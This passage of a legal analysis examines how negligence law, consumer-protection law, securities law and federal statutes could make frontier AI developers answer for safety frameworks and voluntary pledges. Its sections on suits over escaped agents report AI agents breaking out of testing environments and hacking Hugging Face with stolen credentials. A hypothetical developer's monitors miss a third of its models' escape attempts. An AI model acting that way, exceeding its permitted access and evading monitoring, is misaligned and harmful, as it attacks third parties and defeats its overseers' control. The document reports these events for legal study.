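The leading case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports. Some tugs carried radios, but the industry had no general custom of supplying them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

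Under the Restatement, following a custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. A company that obeys a safety statute may still be negligent under the Restatement for failing to do more. If obeying a binding rule isn't a complete defense, following a voluntary framework can't be one either, unless a statute makes it one, as a few states have considered doing.

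NIST recommends that organisations inventory their AI systems, but this doesn't show that the practice is customary. Courts have nevertheless admitted advisory guidelines as well as evidence of custom. Fryc cites two examples. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a child broke a leg on school playground equipment, and a South Carolina appeals court held that the jury should have heard about national playground safety guidelines. Some of those guidelines came from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission and did not bind the school. In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a federal court in Florida wrote that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

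Hurwitz and Lu reached a similar conclusion from a survey of reported cases about technologies from railways to digital platforms. Compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and noncompliance was rarely enough to establish liability. The survey was fairly small, but its results fit the older doctrine. Many of the disputes were about whether the jury should hear about a standard at all. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case over a fatal crash, Tesla sought to use an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels to show that its system needed a driver's full attention. Hurwitz and Lu note that the judge allowed the evidence over the plaintiffs' objection. In August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

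Loper Bright doesn't affect the use of NIST's framework as evidence of reasonable care, because a plaintiff who cites it isn't asking the court to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The framework matters only if it persuades the jury, much as an agency's view under Skidmore carries only as much weight as the judge finds persuasive.

### A $2 million test and a $5 billion harm

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of that precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

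Suppose Alder can pay $2 million for an independent test of a new model's hacking ability. Without the test, there is a 0.1 percent chance that the release will lead to $5 billion of damage.

- Expected loss: P × L = 0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million.
- Burden: B = $2 million.

Skipping the test is therefore negligent if the test was certain to prevent the harm. No test is that reliable, but one with a 50 percent chance of preventing the harm would still save $2.5 million on average, which is more than it costs. Below 40 percent, it would cost more than it saves. Delay also counts as part of the burden. If waiting for the results cost Alder another $4 million in sales, B would exceed P × L even for a perfect test.

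The parties would probably fight hardest over P, the probability of disaster. With a perfect test and no delay, the break-even probability is 0.04 percent. If Alder's expert puts the probability at 0.01 percent, the expected loss is $500,000 and Alder was right to skip the test. Car makers can estimate such probabilities from millions of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic AI incidents.

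The NIST AI RMF doesn't supply any of these numbers. It makes it harder for Alder to argue that nobody had thought of testing, or that testing was impractical, because NIST recommended testing after consulting hundreds of organisations. But the framework doesn't show whether Alder needed this $2 million test or could have relied on a $50,000 one by its own staff. It would therefore help the plaintiff most if Alder had done no testing. A document that described how to test for hacking ability, and how often such tests find problems, would be much better evidence.

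Juries seldom do this arithmetic. The Restatement lists the same three considerations (how likely the harm was, how serious it could be and how burdensome the precaution was) but does not require anyone to put figures on them.

### Defective products and punitive damages

Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it was careful, but the usual test for a defective design is close to negligence because the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A standard can show that the alternative was feasible or, in a failure-to-warn case, what the industry knew at the time. NIST's Generative AI Profile has warned since 2024 that models produce false content that is confidently stated, so a developer that released a model later would have difficulty arguing that this risk was unknown.

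A plaintiff generally can't use a 2026 standard to show that releasing a model in 2024 was negligent. If NIST drops a recommendation in its current revision, developers will cite the deletion as a sign that the precaution was unnecessary.

Most states let manufacturers show that they followed industry standards, Fryc reports, but a minority do not. In Pennsylvania, one of that minority, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of such evidence in *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a case about a collapsed scaffold. The reasoning is that the jury should judge the product, and a manufacturer's good conduct doesn't make a dangerous scaffold safe. Alder's records of following NIST could therefore help it in some states and be useless in others. Fryc goes too far in suggesting that following NIST or ISO standards can be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases. That conflicts with both the Restatement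 and Hurwitz and Lu's survey.

Punitive damages punish especially bad conduct, and following a standard usually helps a company argue that it acted in good faith. Fryc identifies three exceptions:

- The company resisted a safer design to save money, as in *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994).
- It knew of a remaining risk and neither fixed it nor warned customers. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a minivan's seat collapsed backwards in a crash and killed a baby.
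- It knowingly endangered people in some other way, as in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Ford* (1995).

These exceptions could cause trouble for AI developers that take the NIST AI RMF seriously. If Alder maps its risks as NIST advises, records that its model could help hackers, accepts that risk and tells nobody, those records could become the plaintiff's best evidence. A company that never looked for the risk would leave less evidence that it knew, but would also look more careless.

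### Have courts already adopted the NIST AI RMF?

Fryc claims that judges already rely on the NIST AI RMF and similar frameworks to decide what reasonable care requires. The cases Fryc cites don't support this. *Elledge* and *Cook* were decided long before the framework existed, and Fryc cites the one AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, only as an example of a product liability suit. A web search found no opinion that uses the NIST AI RMF this way, but it could have missed some because many trial rulings are available only in legal databases. Hurwitz and Lu, who studied reported cases on technology standards, also say that courts have adopted few AI standards.

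*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law", though elsewhere it refers more cautiously to "potential legal weight". It relies on the tugboat case and older scholarship about customs. The news site Forkast argues that NIST's standards for AI agents are rapidly becoming binding in practice. It cites *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a case about the theft of employees' personal data, in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that an employer had a duty to protect the data it collected. The case had not gone to trial, so the court did not decide which precautions were reasonable or whether a NIST document defined them.

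These claims are more convincing as predictions. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects courts to determine what reasonable care means from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. Given *Elledge*, judges are unlikely to keep the NIST AI RMF from juries in every case. However, AI standards have arrived unusually early. Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts saw decades of railway and car accidents before standards settled, and that those standards reflected what engineers had learned from the accidents. A defendant can fairly argue that much of the NIST AI RMF is educated guesswork by comparison.

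### The chatbot cases

The most important AI ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of her claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only what Garcia could try to prove.

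Conway held that the companies owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the chatbots' messages. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. None of these rulings relied on an AI framework. She allowed a claim of negligence per se, but it rested on a Florida criminal statute about sexual conduct towards children online, and the two sides had barely argued the point.

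Conway also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app. A developer such as Alder could face the same argument if it helped a customer build Alder's model into a dangerous product. A developer that only published its technology would be safer, because Conway said that publishing it would not by itself make Google a component supplier.

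Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they had been negligent. *Garcia* is encouraging for other plaintiffs, but *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that such early wins may give "false hope" about how the cases will end.

OpenAI faces many similar suits. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) reports ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General asserts authority to bring common-law claims in the public interest, so the state may not need an individual victim as plaintiff. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that seven families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge,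 British Columbia, have also sued. In October, the nonprofit Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on what reasonable care required, and some may end before a court reaches that question. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees that there was no duty, any negligence claim fails regardless of which safety framework OpenAI followed.

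### Suits over escaped agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has led to at least three suits in California state court, none of which appears to rest on negligence.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system without permission. LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

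The January law removes one defense but doesn't make developers automatically liable. LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI can point out that its agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's simpler position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous agents is still an open legal question.

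Four nonprofits brought a broader case on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order rather than damages and argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. On this theory, following a framework would do little to help a developer, because the activity would be too dangerous even with the best available precautions. Tort law has a similar idea. Courts once treated flying as so hazardous that aviators had to pay for damage they caused on the ground, however careful they were.

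Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the third suit on California's behalf. His office alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

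OpenAI answered that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In a negligence case, that would be an argument from custom, which is not a complete defense under *The T.J. Hooper*. If all the leading labs tested dangerous models in environments that the models could escape, a jury could find that the whole industry had been careless. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if it could show that no safer method was available at a reasonable cost.

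The plaintiffs had good reasons not to claim negligence. None of them owned the hacked computers, and many courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. These suits could therefore end without a ruling on how carefully a developer must contain its agents.

### Insurance as a private channel

Even without a court ruling, insurers could make it hard for developers to refuse a framework. For example, an insurer might sell liability policies only to developers that follow the NIST AI RMF, or refuse to cover harm from untested models. Hurwitz and Lu list insurance among the ways that voluntary standards can become mandatory in practice, but observe that AI does not yet have a mature system of insurers and certifiers. There is little public evidence that insurers make coverage depend on a particular AI framework.

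Nuclear power is a possible model. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But Congress also capped nuclear operators' liability in 1957. AI developers have no such cap, and their largest risks may be uninsurable. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers are more likely to set useful conditions for ordinary products, such as a hiring tool or a lesion detector, than for the dangers particular to frontier models.

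### The problems of causation and vagueness

Och thinks causation may be the hardest part of a negligence case about AI. A model can give different answers to similar prompts, its developer may have replaced it since the accident, and people often make their own decisions between its output and the injury. Suppose a criminal uses Alder's model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital has to show that the test Alder skipped would probably have revealed the danger and that Alder would then have fixed it. It must also answer the argument that the criminal would have succeeded with another model. The claim is very unlikely to succeed if Alder's only lapse was not keeping an inventory of its systems.

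Causation is easier to prove when an AI agent acts alone. OpenAI itself said that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers, so a plaintiff would not have to speculate about what a human user might have done. In less obvious cases, NIST's advice to document and monitor systems may matter more for causation than for breach, because version histories and logs can show which model did what and can clear a developer whose model was not involved.

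The vagueness of the NIST AI RMF is a more serious obstacle to using it as evidence. The playground guidelines in *Elledge* dealt with the physical design of equipment, so an expert could compare the climbing bars with them. The NIST AI RMF leaves so much to each company that Alder can usually say it followed the framework in its own way. A plaintiff's expert can fill some of the gaps by explaining what competent developers do under each heading, but much of the argument then depends on that expert's testimony, which the defence's own expert can contest.

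For this reason, a company's internal rules may help plaintiffs more than NIST's guidance. Och expects plaintiffs to argue that a company's policies and public statements show what it considered reasonable, and advises companies to adopt policies they can carry out. A jury can easily understand that Alder required two weeks of testing and stopped after three days, but it may not know what "manage" means in the NIST AI RMF.

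## When can a company be held to its own voluntary safety promises?

A company's public safety promise usually becomes enforceable when it misleads people who buy the company's products or shares. American law has no general rule that companies must keep their public promises. Whoever sues has to show deception, a breach of contract, or a breach of a statute such as California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Specific promises are much easier to enforce than vague ones, and the main AI pledges contain both.

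### Promises to the government since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Congress and federal agencies have not issued such regulations, so the commitments may still apply by their own terms.

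NIST's testing centre, CAISI, signed further agreements with developers in May 2026. Customers and investors normally can't sue over a breach, because only the developer and the agency are parties to the agreement. Government research agreements also commonly let either side withdraw on notice.

Executive Order 14409 sets a 30-day review window for voluntary access to unreleased models, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In early August the White House reviewed a testing framework under the order with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that the threshold for which models the framework covers is classified. Because the White House has not published the framework, it is nearly useless to outsiders as a promise. They can't check whether a developer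 kept to it, and customers can't have relied on words they never saw. A developer that advertises its participation, however, makes a public claim of its own.

### What the companies signed in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed a short pledge at the White House. News reports call it either the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) or the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both titles refer to the same document. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a sentence from the Joint Commitment about eventually writing its steps into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes almost exactly the same sentence from the accord that Trump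 posted online, and lists the same signatories.

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some lists name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

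The accord describes four layers of safeguards:

1. "Robust internal controls" monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor" or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

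The closing sentence matters most legally because it states that, whether or not the law requires these steps, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Without it, a company could describe the four layers as recommendations to the industry.

The accord originally had no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to some dates, which the White House published on X. Each company will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, according to Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each will also have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to hold a board committee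 meeting by then, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Who could enforce such a promise?

| Legal basis | Who can sue | What they must prove | Usual result of a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | An order, often without a fine |
| State consumer law | The attorney general and often customers | Much the same, though customers usually also need a loss | Penalties, refunds or a court order |
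| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also prove a loss | Penalties or damages |
| Contract | The other party | A binding promise and a breach | Damages |

### Deception under the FTC Act

The FTC's 1983 policy statement sets out three elements of a deception case under section 5 of the FTC Act. The company must have made a representation or left something out, that representation or omission must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. Courts have applied these elements for decades, so Loper Bright probably changes little here.

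A developer that broke the accord might claim that it told its customers nothing, since it signed the pledge with the President and the White House published the December dates. But the accord refers to building "trust with customers and the public", so the developer would struggle to argue that customers were not part of the audience. The FTC would have a much easier case if the developer had repeated the pledge on its website or in a sales presentation.

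Materiality is harder to establish because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care whether an auditor has checked its developer's controls on biological weapons. However, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and its policy statement treats claims that significantly involve safety the same way. A developer could try to rebut the presumption with evidence about why people chose its product. This would probably work better for a free chatbot than for a model sold to hospitals, whose security staff are likely to ask about audits before buying.

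A missed deadline may not be deceptive either. Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, announces that it will hire an auditor by 31 December and sincerely plans to, but negotiations drag on until February. Its announcement honestly described its plans. The FTC would have a better case if Alder never intended to hire anyone, had no realistic prospect of doing so in time, or kept telling customers about an audit that had not started.

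Privacy policies are the best precedent. For most of the internet's history, no general federal law required American companies to publish one, but the FTC has treated false statements in them as deceptive since the late 1990s. In 2002, the FTC accused Microsoft of exaggerating the security of Passport, a service that stored users' passwords and payment details, even though the agency had found no break-in. In 2020, it accused Zoom of falsely promising "end-to-end" encryption for video calls, because Zoom had kept keys that could unlock its customers' meetings. Neither case depended on proof that a criminal had exploited the weakness. By the same reasoning, the FTC could act over a false claim about AI safety testing before the untested model hurt anybody.

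These cases are also limited as precedents because Microsoft's and Zoom's customers were protecting their own information, whereas much of frontier AI safety concerns harm to people who aren't customers. No public FTC case appears to rest on the 2023 commitments or the accord.

### Why the first violation usually brings an order

Microsoft and Zoom paid no fine. Section 5 mainly lets the FTC order a company to stop deceiving people, and a company that breaks the order can face civil penalties. The FTC used to get around this limit by asking courts to make companies repay money under another section of the Act, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section does not authorise such awards.

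The FTC can seek money for a first violation in some other situations, such as when a company breaks a binding FTC rule or engages in a practice it knows the FTC has already found deceptive in a contested case. Settlements don't count, and no contested decision on AI safety promises appears to exist.

An order can still change a company's behaviour. FTC orders over data security often last 20 years and require an outside assessment every two years, as Zoom's did. If the FTC obtained a similar order against a developer that had lied about its audits, the audits would become compulsory.

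The second violation can be expensive. The maximum penalty for violating an order was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. If an order required Alder to keep an outside auditor and it went 200 days without one, the maximum would be 200 × $53,088, or about $10.6 million. The maximum can be much higher when many users are affected. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012 without paying a fine, then agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the resulting order.

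It is unclear whether the current FTC would bring a first case. Duball points out that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in October that he then chose the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to help lead the White House task force that negotiated the December dates. Ferguson therefore knows what the companies agreed to. But he would have to accuse companies he has been working with, and the President can now dismiss FTC commissioners who displease him. Customers can't bring a case themselves, because the FTC Act doesn't let private individuals sue.

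### State consumer law

State attorneys general don't need the President's approval, and many can seek penalties for a first violation. California's unfair competition and false advertising laws each allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count each time a company made the misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies partly on the unfair competition law.

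A developer might argue that a pledge signed at the White House is political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument after a California activist, Marc Kasky, accused it of lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. Nike settled before a trial. The decision helps anyone suing over AI safety promises in California, since "an auditor checks our models" is also a factual claim about a company's operations, but it helps less against an executive's opinion about the future of AI.

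### Promises to investors

Investors may have better reasons than customers to care about safety claims, because a serious incident could cost a developer a large part of its value. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are already publicly traded. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share offering leaked in September 2026. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its offering but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Federal securities fraud law also covers private sales.

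In an ordinary fraud suit, investors must show that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money when the truth came out. In a public offering, buyers can generally recover from the company without proving intent if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a material falsehood. A developer that copies its safety pledge into the registration statement therefore takes on much more risk than one that posts it on a blog.

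Warnings like Anthropic's reduce the risk but don't remove it. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning that security problems could happen when it allegedly knew one already had. A developer could similarly mislead investors if it warns that its models might escape their test environments but omits that some already have.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds is the closest precedent for AI safety statements. Russian hackers had used the company's software to reach its customers, including federal agencies. SolarWinds had published a security statement on its website saying that it followed NIST's cybersecurity framework and controlled who could access its systems. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York threw out most of the case but let the fraud claim over this statement continue, focusing on its specific assertions about access controls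 and passwords. He dismissed the claims over press releases and blog posts that praised the company's security in general terms. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no jury decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

### Contract

The accord is probably not a contract. The companies received nothing definite in return for their promises, and words such as "voluntary" and "morally binding" suggest that nobody intended to create legal duties. Even if the government could sue to enforce it, members of the public could do so only by showing that the parties meant to give them enforceable rights.

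Customers have had trouble enforcing even promises made directly to them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to the government despite a privacy policy on its website. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim, partly because the policy was a general statement and they did not allege that they had read it. A business that wants to rely on a developer's safety promise should have it written into the purchase agreement.

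### Two sentences on Alder's website

Suppose Alder makes two safety claims on its website: "An outside auditor reviews our controls" and "We have robust internal controls." The auditor's contract ended in March, and Alder did not replace the auditor. Alder's monitoring software misses about a third of its models' attempts to reach the internet.

By September the first sentence is false, and a regulator can prove it with the expired contract and a copy of the web page. Reasonable customers would take the sentence to mean that the reviews are still going on, and a business customer could easily treat them as a reason to buy. The sentence omits how many controls the auditor reviews and whether Alder passed, which gives Alder some room to defend itself. If Alder had kept the auditor but let it examine only the office door locks, the FTC would have to argue that customers understood "our controls"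 to mean the controls on Alder's models, as they almost certainly would.

The second sentence is harder to challenge. Alder will call it puffery, the legal term for praise so general that reasonable people don't rely on it. Courts dismiss many claims on this ground because they can't test whether a word such as "robust" is true. If software catches two-thirds of escape attempts, one expert might call it poor while Alder's expert calls it the best available. Hurwitz and Lu call technical standards "representational anchors" in deception and warranty cases. If Alder had written that its controls met a named standard, the court could measure them against that standard.

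Calling a statement puffery doesn't always protect a company. If Alder had no internal controls, the second sentence would be false however loosely a judge read "robust". Alder would also risk liability if its managers had written to each other that the controls didn't work. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a share offering, the Supreme Court held that even an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts that undermine it. Some courts are also less willing to treat general claims as puffery. In 2024 the highest local court in Washington, D.C., let an environmental group sue Coca-Cola over sustainability statements, many of them broad or aspirational.

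The accord uses both kinds of language. Its promise of an external auditor resembles Alder's first sentence, and the December deadline makes a breach easier to prove. Its promise of "robust internal controls" covers the work that most directly prevents accidents, but it is the part a court is most likely to treat as puffery.

### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a rubric and scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

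A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the scores reflect only what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise, they can't enforce it. An outside auditor could solve this by inspecting the defences privately and publishing only a conclusion. The accord requires companies to hire an auditor but, as far as its reported terms show, doesn't require them to publish the results.

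The wording of a promise also affects whether anyone can tell if a company kept it. "Invest in cybersecurity" specifies no amount, so almost any spending would count. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria to work out what each framework commits its company to do, because new laws increasingly rely on these documents.

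### Would enforcement make companies promise less?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, that the accord leaves companies free to decide how much oversight they get. The criticism is fair, because under the text each company chooses its own auditor and writes the standards the auditor will check. Deception law can't fix that, because a company doesn't deceive anyone by setting itself a low standard and truthfully saying so.

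In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The best argument for this view is that companies can agree on new safeguards faster than Congress can. The accord went from a conversation at a state dinner to six signatures in about a week. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and a pledge is easier to update than a statute. However, Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

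Deception law, like SB 53, gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises. A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, and privacy law limits this only a little. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, of weakening its privacy policy and then applying the new version to information it had collected under the old one. Gateway had to give up the $4,608 it had earned by renting out that information. But companies can still offer new customers weaker terms, and the old terms protect much less when a safety promise is about future models.

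This is a good reason not to rely on deception law alone, but false promises should still be punished. If developers could lie about audits without consequence, customers would have no reason to believe the honest ones, and an honest developer would gain little by paying for an audit. Companies will also keep making specific promises where vague ones would lose them sales. A bank that asks Alder for the name of its auditor and the date of the last review is unlikely to accept "robust internal controls" as an answer. But people who could be harmed by Alder's model and aren't its customers can't bargain for those details.

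## Which existing statutes could an agency use to regulate frontier AI?

Regulators can protect people who have no contract with a developer, but only if a statute gives them the power. Existing statutes probably let the federal government require frontier developers to submit reports. These statutes give weak support to mandatory testing before release, and hardly any to a general licensing system for models released in the United States.

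### Three measures, and an agency that can't impose them

Suppose the government wants one of three things from Alder, the developer from the earlier examples:

- **Reports.** Every quarter, Alder tells the government about its large training runs and hands over the results of its safety tests.
- **Tests.** Alder must test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before releasing it.
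- **A licence.** Alder may not release a model until an official approves it.

Alder can obey a reporting rule without changing how it builds or sells its models. A testing rule adds cost and delay. A licensing rule is much more restrictive because it lets the government keep a finished product off the market.

NIST can't order any of these, because no statute lets it or its testing centre, CAISI, subpoena developers, fine them or delay a release. However, an agency with power over Alder could ask CAISI to do the technical work. The most likely partner is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department.

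### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the President could direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the President demand any information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and BIS often surveys companies for this purpose. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

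The Biden administration tried to use section 705 on AI. In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or planned to within six months. They would have had to answer questions about the training, the ownership and security of the model weights, and the results of any red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too. BIS thought no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. It apparently never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

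A similar rule would have a good chance in court. The words "in his discretion" are an express delegation, so a judge should accept a reasonable choice about what information the government needs. But a judge would still decide what the Act covers. The Act's definition of national defence includes military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). That definition easily covers questions about whether Alder's model could attack a power grid, but not questions about whether it gives teenagers bad advice.

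Presidents have read the definition broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million for upgrades to coal-fired power plants. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, writes that the Act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government". But these projects are weak precedents for regulating AI, because a subsidy rarely harms anyone in a way that lets them sue, while a company that the government orders to hand over its test results can go to court immediately.

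Alder's best objection may be that section 705 requires the government, before demanding data, to make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. If Alder voluntarily shares its test results with CAISI, or reports to California under SB 53, it could argue that BIS should check with those agencies first.

Section 705 is a weaker basis for compulsory testing. It clearly covers the results of tests that Alder has already run. It also lets officials inspect a company's "property", and BIS could argue that this power includes running its own tests on a model stored on Alder's servers. A judge might accept that argument, though Congress had factories and ledgers in mind in 1950. Even so, section 705 does not require Alder to wait for the results before releasing the model.

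Another part of the Act lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and prioritize them over other work. Such a contract could perhaps require Alder to help with testing, but it would not stop Alder from selling to other customers. The President can control a product's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding, among other things, that it is "scarce". A model that Alder can copy at almost no cost is hard to call scarce, although the chips it runs on may be scarce.

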